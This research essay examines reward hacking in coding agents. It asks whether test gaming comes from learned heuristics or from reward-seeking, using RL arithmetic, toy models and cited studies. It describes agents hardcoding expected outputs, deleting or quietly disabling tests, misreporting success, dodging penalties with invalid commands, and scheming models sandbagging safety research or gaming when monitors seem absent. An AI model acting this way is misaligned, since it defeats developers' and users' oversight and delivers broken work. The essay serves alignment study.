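# Forecasting how AI agents behave after training: learned heuristics or reward-seeking

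## How coding agents are trained and what test gaming is

A coding agent is a language model that does software work by reading and editing files, running commands and looking at the output until the task seems finished. Developers use these agents to fix bugs, add features and, increasingly, write whole programs. Sometimes an agent engages in test gaming, which means making its work pass the checks without doing what the checks are meant to verify. It may write the expected answers straight into the program or, in an example from *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark for this behaviour, delete the failing tests and leave the bug unfixed. Researchers often discuss test gaming under the broader terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming". *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if it scores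 highly but developers or users did not intend it.

The pattern is older than language models. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes a program that steered a virtual boat in circles to collect power-ups instead of finishing the race. According to NIST, the US standards agency, developers of large language models began to encounter the problem as they started using reinforcement learning for complex tasks such as software development. People still disagree about why agents also game tests in ordinary use, where usually nothing computes a score, and what the answer implies for future agents.

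### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Training starts with pretraining. A training program runs the model on an enormous amount of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. A pretrained model can continue a half-written Python file quite well, but it has had little practice at completing a task.

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trained a coding agent. Cursor took an existing model with about a trillion weights and continued its pretraining on data that was mostly code. It then briefly trained the model to imitate worked examples before starting reinforcement learning.

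In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make whatever scored well more likely. Nobody has to show the model a right answer. The score is called the reward, and the grader may be a set of test cases, some other program, or a second language model acting as a judge. Cursor, for example, rewards correct, succinct code that follows good engineering practice, and penalizes such things as to-do items that the agent creates and never finishes.

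An episode is the set of actions that share one reward, and for coding agents it can be long. In the training recipe that *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes, the agent can only run shell commands, and a test script scores the result after tens to hundreds of these steps. If the agent made a good decision at step 12 and a dubious one at step 80, and the tests passed, both get credit.

The tasks mostly come from real software projects. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) builds them from GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. The team separates the repair from the tests that came with it, rolls the code back to its broken state and asks the agent to fix it. Before using a task, the team confirms that the test script fails on the broken code and passes on the repaired code. After each attempt, the script returns pass or fail, and that result is the reward.

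The weight update is simple in outline. The training program picks a task, lets the model attempt it several times, and compares the rewards. Leaving out a number of refinements, it moves the weights in proportion to

Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log π(attemptᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, r̄ is the group's average reward, and ∇ log π(attemptᵢ) is the direction to move the weights to make that attempt more likely. The update makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. The expression has no term for how an attempt earned its reward.

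### A failing test suite and two ways to pass it

In an invented example, a program converts durations such as "1h30m" into seconds. A bug makes it drop the minutes whenever there are hours, so "1h30m" comes out as 3,600 instead of 5,400. Two tests fail, one checking that "1h30m" gives 5,400 and the other that "2h05m" gives 7,500. The agent's task is to make the test suite pass.

The agent can fix the bug, or it can hardcode the expected outputs with two lines that return 5,400 when the input is exactly "1h30m" and 7,500 when it is "2h05m". The test suite passes either way. A user who later types "3h10m" will get 11,400 from the repaired program and 10,800 from the hardcoded one.

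If this task is used in training, with those two tests as the grader, the model might make a group of eight attempts in which three fix the bug, two hardcode the outputs and three fail. A pass earns 1 and a failure 0, so the average reward is 0.625. Each passing attempt scores 0.375 above that average, whether it fixed the bug or hardcoded the outputs. The training update therefore reinforces both behaviors, and nothing in the reward favors the real fix.

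Now suppose the bug is harder, so that none of the eight attempts repairs it and one hardcodes the outputs. The average reward drops to 0.125, and the hardcoded attempt is the only one reinforced, with a push of +0.875. On this arithmetic, hard tasks with weak tests reinforce gaming most strongly. The usual filtering of tasks doesn't necessarily help. The *Rufus-Air* recipe discards tasks that the current model always or never solves, which is sensible because a group with identical rewards produces no update. But if "solves" means "passes the script", a task that the model can pass only by hardcoding will sometimes count as solved, so the filter keeps it.

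The obvious remedy is to hide some tests from the agent. In the benchmark *EvilGenie* (2025), the agent works in a folder that holds the problem, a file of test cases and the script that runs them. It can read and edit all of these, so it can hardcode the cases or tamper with the script. *EvilGenie* also includes up to ten hidden cases that the agent is not told about. A hidden test on "3h10m" would expose the hardcoded converter. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared results on visible and hidden tests and caught a far larger version of the same trick, in which an agent produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs instead of a working compiler.

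Hidden tests narrow the gap between what the grader measures and what the developer wants, but some of the gap is hard to remove. The Qwen Team found training tasks with instructions of only a few words and no context, tests that checked something unrelated to the request, and tests that counted a typo as the correct output. It also reviewed how one of its models behaved on such tasks after closing off several known loopholes. In 30% of attempts, the model fitted its code to the visible tests. About 52% of those attempts still passed and earned the reward, compared with 60% of all attempts. This comparison may understate how well the strategy works if the model uses it mainly on hard tasks. The model retrieved an existing solution in only about 4% of attempts, and 72% of those passed.

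The team then ran reinforcement learning with and without a monitor that penalised suspicious ways of getting information, such as looking up the original pull request. Without the monitor, the pass rate could keep rising while a growing share of the passes came from shortcuts. Averaged over three benchmarks, 28.6% of the unmonitored model's attempts passed but were flagged by the monitor, compared with 0.6% for the model trained with monitoring. Passes that were not flagged rose from 40% to 61%. These figures treat every unflagged pass as clean, including any that used a shortcut missing from the monitor's list. The gap between the two runs is still large, and about what we would expect from the update rule.

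### What changes after release

Deployment is the use of the finished model for real work. The weights are usually fixed during deployment, and normally nobody computes a reward. A developer who asks an agent to repair the duration converter gets code back and either keeps it or doesn't. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difference from training with the example of discussing a software design with an agent. The discussion has no hidden score or answer key, and it is hard to say what successful cheating would be.

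Some agents continue to be trained after deployment. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards and ships a retrained agent as often as every five hours. This agent also learned to game its training. At first, the training system discarded any example in which the agent issued an invalid command to one of its tools. The agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid commands as failures. Most of what follows concerns the ordinary case, in which the weights stay fixed after deployment.

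Some agents still game tests in ordinary use. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. It also reports that some agents reasoned they should not disable tests and then quietly disabled them.

There is decent evidence that reinforcement learning contributes to test gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, each consisting of a model and a version of it trained further, mainly with reinforcement learning. On tasks with an exploitable flaw, the further-trained model exploited the flaw more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%, and the increase was much steeper on coding tasks than on others. Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, since the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough into a task to cheat.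 The tasks were also constructed tests, several of which included information on how the model would score, so they fall somewhere between training and real use. More direct evidence comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to the same researchers, Anthropic attributed one model's hardcoding after release at least partly to hardcoding that had been rewarded in training.

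The behaviour persists after release because the weights are not reset, so whatever tendency training strengthened is still there. It is harder to tell which tendency that was.

### Why a forecast needs a cause

Forecasters can use the rate at which today's agents hardcode outputs to predict the future rate, as long as the agents' tasks and supervision stay similar. If those conditions change, the current rate alone is no guide, because it doesn't show what the behaviour depends on.

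Two students who prepare for every exam by memorising past papers illustrate the problem. One does it out of habit, and an open textbook is enough to set it off. The other wants the grade and has worked out that memorising past papers is the easiest way to get it. Their marks are the same, and a teacher who watched them for years could not tell them apart. If the exams stopped, the first student would keep memorising old papers to no purpose, while the second would give it up unless something suggested that somebody was still marking. If the school changed the exam instead, the second student would switch methods within a week, while the first might carry on as before.

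*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known machine learning example of the same kind. Researchers rewarded an agent in a video game for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right. On the training levels, this looked the same as wanting the coin, and the difference matters only once someone moves the coin.

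Hardcoding in the duration converter is ambiguous in the same way. On the heuristic account, a test that keeps failing triggers a habit that training reinforced, while on the reward-seeker account, the agent hardcodes because it believes a grader will score the result well. Both accounts predict the same code in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an Alignment Forum post about how training selects for motives, argues that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

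One of the changes to forecast, already under way, is that agents are taking on longer tasks. Task horizon means the length of the work an agent takes on, usually measured by how long a skilled person would need for it. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, timed people on software tasks and then estimated the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to nearly two hours for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, and it has risen considerably since. Other researchers count lines of code or tool calls instead, and their figures are hard to convert into hours. At a long horizon, the duration converter might be one of several hundred functions in a scheduling system that the agent builds from scratch, and everything the agent builds afterwards could depend on a hardcoded answer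 in it.

Reinforcement learning is easiest when a script can quickly check the result, which is a large part of why it has worked so well for code. Users now also ask the same models for market analyses, experiment plans and legal drafts, which have no test suite. It isn't obvious what hardcoding would look like in these tasks. The closest equivalent may be making up a figure to fill a required cell in a table.

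The remaining change is weaker oversight. Oversight is everything people or their tools do to check and correct an agent's work, such as reading the code, running hidden tests and searching the logs for shortcuts. It need not involve a reward, and it can lapse while the agent keeps working. Zhao and colleagues argue that agents on long tasks already write more code than any developer can review, which leaves the automated test suite as the only check. If that suite contains only the two tests for "1h30m" and "2h05m", the hardcoded converter goes into the product without anyone having read it.

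## The two accounts of test gaming: learned heuristics and reward-seeking

The heuristic and reward-seeker accounts are rival descriptions of what in an agent's weights makes it likely to hardcode the answers for "1h30m" and "2h05m". Both grew out of an older argument about what reinforcement learning does to agents in general.

### Habits that training reinforced

On the heuristic account, test gaming is a set of habits, each of which pairs a cue with an action. For example, when a test still fails after several edits, the agent might add a special case for that test's input. Neither the cue nor the action involves a score, so the agent can act on the habit without any concept of reward, even though reward during training instilled it.

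Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made the best-known case for the learned-heuristics account in 2022, arguing that trained agents do not in general optimise reward. The weight update strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and in a robot that has just put trash in a bin, that computation was presumably about trash. If the robot learns that a button triggers the update, it has no obvious reason to press it, because training never reinforced thoughts about buttons. Turner suggested replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to remove the suggestion of pleasure.

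Training favours agents that get high reward, but Turner thinks it doesn't follow that training will produce agents that want reward. Evolution favoured humans who passed on their genes, yet most humans pursue other things. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, as running to the right did in the video game with the coin.

This is a good argument against inferring reward-seeking from the definition of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that reward-seeking is unlikely. Turner has since dropped one of its premises. In 2022 he pictured an agent that acquires its habits first and learns about reward much later, roughly as a child does. Language models, however, have read about graders, test suites and reward before reinforcement learning begins. A thought like "the script probably checks only these two inputs" can therefore occur in the first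 week of that training, and the update can strengthen it. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. Hardcoding two outputs doesn't meet that standard. He classes it as an unintended way of satisfying the specification, which he distinguishes from tampering with the reward signal. On this view, even frequent test gaming is not by itself evidence that the agent cares about reward.

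Alex Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the most general version of the heuristic account in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). Mallen describes a "kludge", a set of motivations that together earn maximum reward if they are weighted correctly. A coding agent might have one motivation to pass correct tests, another to pass faulty tests, and a third to write what a judging model rates highly. Some motivations rarely affect behaviour. For example, a motivation to pass faulty tests has no effect until the agent encounters a faulty test. Others are active only in certain contexts. Mallen mentions a model, studied at Anthropic, that was motivated to game its rewards in coding tasks but behaved well in chat.

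A kludge can also contain rules with no goal behind them, such as closing every bracket. The concept is loose enough to describe any behaviour, because one can always posit a separate motivation for each output in each context. Mallen counts this as an advantage, since goals and rote habits then fit in one framework. It is also a danger for forecasting, because the heuristic account yields no predictions until someone specifies the cues, and a defender who specifies them after seeing the behaviour can make the account fit any result.

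### Actions chosen for their score

On the reward-seeker account, the agent chooses actions because it believes they will score well with a grader. It hardcodes the two durations because it has worked out that the grader consists of two tests and that hardcoding is the easiest way to pass them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such an agent a "reward-on-the-episode seeker". It values the score for its own sake, but only within the episode. Carlsmith warns that people move too quickly from assuming an agent "wants the reward that training pushes it to maximise" to assuming it "wants as much reward as possible for all time". The second kind of agent would have reasons to make long-term plans that the first lacks.

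Carlsmith compares reward-seeking with related motives using the example of three engineers at a widget company. One wants to make the widget the company ordered. Another prefers a slightly different design that happens to get good reviews. The third, the reward-seeker, cares only about the performance review. If the company starts reviewing something other than widgets, the third engineer's work will change the most.

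A reward-seeker's behavior can depend a good deal on where an episode ends. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) points out that an episode need not coincide with a transcript, because shared reward defines it. Suppose training gives an agent a separate reward for reviewing its own code and admitting to shortcuts. The review is then a separate episode, even if it directly follows the coding. A pure reward-seeker writing the review gains nothing by protecting the code's score, and if honesty earns reward, it should report its own hardcoding as readily as someone else's.

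Reward is only one of several things that an agent of this general type might pursue. Mallen uses "fitness-seeker" for the wider family, whose members ultimately pursue influence over the deployed model's behaviour, or something that closely causes it, such as reward or reinforcement. An influence-seeker, which would give up current reward to keep shaping the model's behaviour, belongs to it. So does an agent that cares only about the reinforcement of its current action. In basic reinforcement learning, the quantity that reinforces the action at step t is the return

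Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where each r is a reward and γ is a discount, at most 1, on later rewards. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode, then, leaving discounting aside, every action has the same return, and an agent that seeks return on each action behaves just like one that seeks reward on the episode. The two come apart when a training set-up rewards different steps by different standards.

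Redwood Research explicitly excludes rote patterns, such as hardcoding the answers to faulty tests, from the family of fitness-seekers. This exclusion distinguishes the two accounts. An agent that hardcodes answers is a fitness-seeker only if it does so in order to score well.

A schemer also performs well in training, but as a means to power for some longer-term goal. In Mallen's stock example, the agent wants a world full of paperclips. It needs power to make them and needs to survive training to get power, so it does whatever scores well. Scheming belongs in the comparison because it would look the same in training, though it isn't a third account of why today's agents hardcode tests.

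### Telling a reflex from a pursuit

In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, nostalgebraist proposes distinguishing reflexes instilled by reward from flexible reward-seeking by how each responds to new evidence. A reflex persists even when the evidence shows that it no longer serves its purpose, while a reward-seeking model changes how it pursues reward to fit the evidence.

The essay's example of a reflex is the mannered prose of Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic. It probably comes from a judging model that rewarded certain turns of phrase, presumably because somebody thought users would like them. When a user says they dislike these phrases, Fable explains perceptively why they don't work for that reader, then keeps using them. If the model were pursuing the reader's approval, it would try something else. Or suppose every training environment had the same security hole,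 and a particular command always exploited it. The trained agent might begin each session on a customer's machine with that command, even though it fails every time because it refers to a folder that doesn't exist there.

For the duration converter, the test could be to tell the agent before it starts that the grader will run 500 randomly generated durations. Hardcoding "1h30m" and "2h05m" would then no longer be enough to pass. An agent with the reflex would hardcode them anyway. A reward-pursuing agent would fix the parser or, if it couldn't, look for another way to pass, perhaps by searching for the program that generates the durations.

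Such a test can mislead in either direction. An agent following a learned heuristic may change its behaviour because the new evidence happens to contain a cue the heuristic responds to. If training penalised hardcoding whenever the instructions mentioned hidden tests, for example, the phrase "randomly generated" might suppress hardcoding without the agent reasoning about what scores. A stronger sign of reward-seeking is a switch to a method the agent can't have practised, made because the evidence implies that this method is the one that scores. Conversely, a reward-seeker that doesn't believe what it reads about the grader will keep hardcoding, and will look as if it is following a learned heuristic.

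Mallen also notes that training may change an agent's beliefs without changing its aims. Suppose an agent wants to do what developers want, so it declines to hardcode the answer to a faulty test and loses reward. The update might make it want to hardcode answers, or it might make it believe that developers like hardcoded answers. An agent with that false belief would stop hardcoding as soon as someone corrected it, so it would seem as flexible as a reward-seeker even though it never cared about a grader. Identifying a reward-seeker therefore requires evidence of how the agent responds to what the grader scores, separately from what the developer wants.

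The line between reflex and pursuit may also not be sharp. One reader replied to nostalgebraist that more varied training would tie reflexes to more features of the situation, gradually making them clever enough to be hard to tell from pursuit. The essay's rule of thumb is that pursuit, unlike a reflex, needs reasoning in the moment, but this is hard to apply because models can do some reasoning without writing it down. Still, researchers can observe whether behaviour follows evidence about the grader, and few other ways of stating the disagreement give them something to observe.

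### Why the same behaviour fits every motive

If the accounts are so different, one might expect training to favour one of them. Mallen's behavioral selection model shows why it mostly doesn't.

The model's basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the AI that influences its actions. The habit of special-casing a failing test is one, and so is a tendency to choose whatever seems likely to score. Mallen measures a pattern's influence by the difference its removal would make, and offers this as one way to put a number on it in a given context:

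influence = KL(model without the pattern ‖ intact model)

KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, here the probabilities of the agent's possible next actions. Removing a pattern that has no influence would not change what the agent does. Mallen calls some patterns "motivations" to summarise inputs and outputs, without claiming that the network contains anything resembling a desire.

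Reinforcement learning raises the influence of some patterns and lowers that of others, according to the behaviour they cause. To work out which ones gain, Mallen draws a graph of causes and effects for a simplified coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a judging model. Its main line runs:

actions → tests passed and judge's score → reward on the episode → influence in deployment → long-term power → paperclips, or whatever else power can obtain

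Reward affects a pattern's influence through the weight update. One can assess a pattern by working out what actions it would produce, then following the arrows on the graph to see how much those actions add to the pattern's own influence. For a motivation, it is usually enough to find its goal on the graph and check whether pursuing that goal competently would involve getting reward.

Suppose the converter's test suite has a third test that, because of a typo, expects 2,070 seconds for "45m" instead of the correct 2,700. A correct repair now passes two of the three tests. An agent can pass the third only by adding a special case that returns the wrong answer.

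| Motive | What the agent ultimately aims at | What it does about the faulty test |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | A converter that works | Leaves it failing, or reports it |
| Kludge | Nothing in particular; a failing test triggers the habit | Adds the special case |
| Reward-seeking | A high score on this episode | Adds the special case, because the test counts |
| Scheming | Power after training | Adds the special case, because a high score helps it survive training |

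The last three motives lead to the same reward, so the update treats them identically. It pushes against the intended motive, which leads to one point less. This happens wherever the grader is wrong, whichever of the two accounts is right.

The graph also explains some less obvious cases. An agent might want a large number in the log file where the training system records rewards, even though the log has no effect on the weights. If the agent can raise the number only by passing tests, it also earns real reward, and training strengthens the motive. If it finds a way to edit the log directly, the edit earns no reinforcement. Whether training favors the motive therefore depends on what the agent is able to do, and a motive that survived training in a weak agent might produce quite different behavior in a strong one.

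The equality between motives is only approximate. A schemer may find it worthwhile to sacrifice reward, for example by underperforming on safety research, or it may mistake a trap for a real opportunity and get caught. Developers also examine an agent before releasing it and change the training if they dislike what they find, so reward no longer explains all of the selection, and an agent that seeks reward too openly may never reach deployment. Mallen also concedes that the model accounts poorly for the history of training. If an agent gets caught using a trick early on and never tries it again, it may never discover a subtler version that gets more reward.

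### What favours each account

Mallen compares this to Bayesian reasoning, in which the odds of one hypothesis over another depend on how plausible each was beforehand and how well each fits the data. If a kludge and a reward-seeker fit the training rewards equally well, the rewards don't change the odds between them. The remaining considerations are about which kind of pattern training finds more easily.

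The main reason to expect reward-seeking is that training is diverse. When an agent has no suitable habit for an environment but can see what would score well, the update strengthens its general tendency to act on what would score well. Training reinforces this tendency across all environments, but reinforces a narrow habit only where that habit applies. Mallen compares this to the way language models learn general patterns of text instead of memorising each document. Turner's 2022 argument allowed for a similar effect, since a broad curriculum might reinforce thoughts about reward from many tasks at once.

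Alex Meinke's *Physics of RL* (2026) turns this into mathematics. Meinke sorts an agent's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. If p is the probability of the former, the expected reward in one environment is

R = p·S + (1 − p)·L

where S is the average reward when the agent reasons about reward and L is the average when it relies on what Meinke calls local skill. The difference S − L is the skill gap. If training simply climbs this expected reward, a little calculus gives the push on each quantity, measured in log-odds:

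push on p = p(1 − p)(S − L)

push on L = (1 − p)·L(1 − L)

In a hypothetical case, the agent reasons about reward in 1% of attempts, with S = 0.6 and L = 0.3. The push on p is then about 0.003, and the push on L is about 0.21, which is 70 times as large. Reasoning about reward succeeds twice as often, but it is so rare that local skill has plenty of time to catch up. Once it does, training no longer reinforces reasoning about reward.

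Suppose the agent trains in many such environments at once, and its tendency to reason about reward carries over fully between them while local skill doesn't carry over at all. With 70 environments, the combined push on p equals the push on L in any single environment. Critical diversity is Meinke's term for the number of environments at which reward-seeking wins out. The rarer the reasoning is at the start, the higher this number, and in Meinke's calculations the relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. The pattern also held in simulations where environments differed in difficulty and in their similarity to one another.

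Even if reasoning about reward works no better than habit at first, it can become dominant if the agent gets better at it faster, which Meinke calls higher learnability. It isn't obvious which of the two agents learn faster in practice. An agent that thinks about the grader may explore more effective strategies and apply them to new tasks. But a specific drive, such as an urge to make red test lines turn green, may lead the agent to think of the best strategy sooner.

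Meinke says not to take the model's details too seriously, and its assumptions do matter. The model treats each attempt as either reward-seeking or not and gives the two kinds separate skills, but an agent that wants to pass the tests still has to know how to program. Meinke expects that letting local skill help the reward-seeking attempts would make reward-seeking more likely. A commenter drew nearly the opposite lesson, that if reward-seeking depends mostly on local skill, an agent might do better to use its limited capacity for local skill alone. Nobody has yet measured these quantities in a large training run. The general conclusion is that diversity helps reward-seeking if reasoning about reward gives an advantage and transfers at least as well as habits do. The math behind this seems sound to me, but it hasn't been tested as a forecast.

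The diversity argument has much force only if training varies what earns reward, with judging models, rubrics, style penalties and tests that conflict with one another. A training set may contain bugs from a hundred thousand software projects and still score every fix with a test script, in which case a single urge to make the script pass is enough for nearly all of them. Mallen argues that if developers use only a handful of kinds of reward, one motivation for each kind may be enough.

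Simplicity also tends to favour reward-seeking, because one goal that applies everywhere may take fewer of the network's parameters than a long list of habits, each with its own cue. But a goal that is simple to state can require complex machinery to act on. An agent that pursues the goal "score well", for example, has to work out what the grader is, what it checks and how to satisfy it.

Speed favours habits because an agent that acts directly on a cue skips a chain of reasoning that takes time and could go wrong. But a reward-seeker can save time too. Redwood Research points out that it can store most of its conclusions, acting out of habit on familiar tasks and thinking about the grader only when something looks different. Speed is therefore a reason to expect a lot of habitual behaviour under either account, and weak evidence about which account is correct.

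I think limited exploration is the strongest argument for the heuristics account of agents trained so far. Training can reinforce only what the agent tries. If an agent would attempt some trick once in ten million tries and training includes a million, there is about a 90% chance that the trick never occurs, however much reward it would have received. Mallen thinks many current models probably finish training without having tried various forms of gaming that training would have rewarded, which keeps them closer to the pretrained model. We should then expect an agent that games only in situations like those where it happened to try gaming during training. More training, or a pretrained model that knows more about graders, would weaken this argument. Meinke notes that explicit reasoning about reward has already emerged without anyone trying to produce it.

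Some people expect scheming because there are far more long-term goals that would lead an agent to scheme than ways to be a reward-seeker. But a schemer has to keep working out why scoring well serves its goal, while a reward-seeker simply wants to score well. A schemer also needs an exception, such as "stop seeking reward if something better serves the goal", which may never apply in training. The circuitry for that exception may then degrade from disuse, leaving an agent that seeks only reward.

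### Mixtures and apparent success

These arguments allow for agents that are a mix of types. An agent might mainly want to write working code, but have a small kludge that takes over when working code would lose reward, as with the faulty "45m" test. Mallen treats this as a serious possibility, and it would explain why an agent can be useful on most tasks and still cheat on some. Carlsmith also expects real agents to have mixed motives, and hopes that an analysis of the pure cases will apply to the corresponding parts of a mixed one.

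The hardest mixture to detect is a reward-seeker that acts mostly out of habit. On familiar tasks it behaves like a heuristic agent. It differs only when it notices that a habit would score badly and overrides it. An observer could watch thousands of ordinary coding sessions without seeing an override, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the agent was not a reward-seeker.

Another candidate, the apparent-success seeker, lies between the two accounts. It aims for work that looks successful to whoever might look at it. Mallen's later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, lists it separately from reward-seeking. An apparent-success seeker can be as flexible as a reward-seeker, but it doesn't need to believe that a grader exists. Suppose an agent learns that a script will score its converter and that the script ignores the written summary. A reward-seeker would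 stop polishing the summary, while an apparent-success seeker would keep polishing it as long as somebody might read it.

The distinction is hard to draw in practice because judging models are often shown much the same output as users. An agent that overstates what it has achieved might be seeking a judge's score or the user's approval, or it might simply have a habit of writing cheerful summaries. Applying the reflex test, nostalgebraist leans towards habit, since the overselling persists with users who have made it clear that they hate it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes the misalignment of current models as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking. These judgements are compatible if agents began as collections of habits and are becoming less so, but they imply different forecasts for the next generation.

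### A toy model of the choice

A small model makes the difference between the accounts concrete enough to calculate with. It is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

An agent can do a task honestly or game it. Success scores 1. Honest work succeeds with probability h. Gaming would pass the visible checks with probability e, but it is detected with probability d and then scores zero. The expected score is h for honest work and (1 − d)e for gaming.

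A pure reward-seeker games when

(1 − d)e > h

A heuristic agent games with a fixed probability q whenever its cue appears, and otherwise works honestly. It doesn't compare the two options. If the cue is "a test is still failing", then h, e and d can affect its choice only by affecting whether a test is still failing.

If e = 0.9 and d = 0.1, gaming is worth 0.81. The reward-seeker then repairs an easy bug honestly (h = 0.9) but hardcodes on a hard one (h = 0.1). It would switch to the honest repair on the hard bug if d rose above 1 − h/e, which is about 0.89 here. The heuristic agent hardcodes at rate q on both bugs, regardless of d, until further training changes q.

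The inequality also explains where q comes from. During training, the push on the habit's log-odds for a given task is

q(1 − q)[(1 − d)e − h]

which has the same form as Meinke's push on p. On the easy bug the bracket is 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.09, and on the hard one it is 0.81 − 0.1 = +0.71. If training contains equal numbers of each and the cue appears on both, the average is +0.31 and q climbs towards 1. The habit thus reflects the same costs and benefits that a reward-seeker weighs, averaged over the training tasks and then frozen.

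With q near 1, the heuristic agent earns 0.81 on average. The reward-seeker earns 0.9 on easy bugs and 0.81 on hard ones, an average of 0.855. The crude heuristic earns slightly less, so training puts some pressure on the agent to refine it. Suppose the cue sharpens into "a test is still failing after ten edits", which happens only on hard bugs. The heuristic agent now works honestly on the easy bugs, games the hard ones and also earns 0.855. The two agents then behave identically on every training task, so no amount of data from those tasks can distinguish them. They will behave differently only when the cue no longer matches which option earns more, for instance on a bug that takes ten edits but that the agent is about to solve properly.

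A mixed agent acts on its beliefs about the grader on a share w of occasions and on habit the rest of the time. When the cue is present, it games with probability w + (1 − w)q if gaming increases its expected reward and (1 − w)q if it doesn't. With w = 0.4 and q = 0.5, those probabilities are 70% and 30%. An experimenter who made detection nearly certain would then see gaming fall by more than half but not disappear, and an advocate of either pure account could mistake this result for support.

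For a reward-seeker, h, e and d have to be the agent's own estimates. If it believes that nobody checks for hardcoding, it acts as though d were zero, even if every submission is carefully reviewed. The rule also assumes that there is a score, but in ordinary deployment there usually isn't one. Honest work and gaming then both get no reward, so the inequality doesn't predict which the agent will choose unless it acts as if there were a score.

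## What a reward-seeker does when no reward is computed

An agent that games tests out of habit can keep doing so after training, since it needs only the cue. But the reward that a reward-seeker wants may no longer exist. Redwood Research imagines an agent that has sought reward successfully throughout training and then gets striking evidence that there is none. For example, it might see that its own work has transformed its surroundings, and know that the developer doesn't train on deployed sessions. How it would then behave is quite unclear, possibly even to the agent. It might reflect on what to pursue instead, with unpredictable results. Other possibilities are more straightforward, and they lead to different forecasts.

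### Acting as if there were a score

The agent might carry on as if a grader were scoring it. Redwood Research calls such an agent "conditioning". However strong the evidence that training is over, a conditioning reward-seeker uses its past training to work out the most likely way it could still be in training, and does what would score well in that case. If a customer asks it to fix the duration converter, it may suppose that a script with two test cases will run at the end, as one usually did in training, and hardcode the two answers, 5,400 and 7,500.

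A non-conditioning reward-seeker weights its desire for reward by the probability it assigns to being in training. When it believes that it is in deployment and that nobody is about to modify it, its other motives have more influence. Those motives could make its behavior better or worse. For example, a mostly reward-seeking agent with a little virtue might do better safety research once it believed nobody was training it.

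The toy model needs two more numbers to cover this. Let c be the agent's credence that a grader will score the work, and let w be the value that its other motives place on working honestly, measured in units of reward. Honest work is then worth ch + w to the agent and gaming is worth c(1 − d)e, so it games when

c[(1 − d)e − h] > w

Suppose gaming passes the visible checks with probability e = 0.9, a reviewer catches it with probability d = 0.3, and honest work succeeds with probability h = 0.3. The bracket is 0.63 − 0.30 = 0.33. If w = 0.1, the agent games when c exceeds 0.1/0.33, or about 0.30. A conditioning agent behaves as though c were 1, whatever it believes.

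| Agent | c = 0.9 | c = 0.2 | c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of hardcoding | Hardcodes at rate q | Hardcodes at rate q | Hardcodes at rate q |
| Conditioning reward-seeker, w = 0.1 | Hardcodes | Hardcodes | Hardcodes |
| Non-conditioning reward-seeker, w = 0.1 | Hardcodes | Repairs the bug | Repairs the bug |
| Non-conditioning reward-seeker, w = 0 | Hardcodes | Hardcodes | Indifferent |

The bottom row shows a pure reward-seeker. It has no other motive for reward to outweigh, so it will game if it has any credence above zero that a reward is being computed, and that credence is hard to reduce to zero. Conditioning therefore matters mainly for agents with mixed motives, which real reward-seekers would probably have.

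The table also shows that a conditioning reward-seeker is easy to confuse with an agent that has a strong habit, because neither changes its behavior based on whether a score exists. But the reward-seeker's choice depends on what it thinks a score would reward. If it came to believe that graders catch hardcoding more than about 56% of the time, it would switch to the honest repair, while the agent with the habit would behave as before.

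Conditioning can still produce good behaviour. Meinke has pointed out that a reward-seeker might behave well in unfamiliar situations by doing what a good reward model would reward there if one existed. A good grader would presumably test the duration converter on "3h10m". To predict what a conditioning agent will do, forecasters need to know which grader it imagines.

There may be a grader even where there is no reward. In a July 2026 post on its alignment blog, OpenAI defines reward-seeking as representing a grader and acting on what the grader seems to reward, and it counts a monitor in deployment as a grader. If an agent also treats monitors as graders, c stays high wherever the agent suspects that a monitor is reading its work, even though nobody will update its weights.

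### Whether training selects for conditioning

There is a simple argument that training favors conditioning. An agent in training will sometimes mistake a training task for real use. A non-conditioning agent may then "slack off", as Redwood Research puts it, and lose reward. A conditioning agent never makes this mistake, so training reinforces whatever makes an agent condition.

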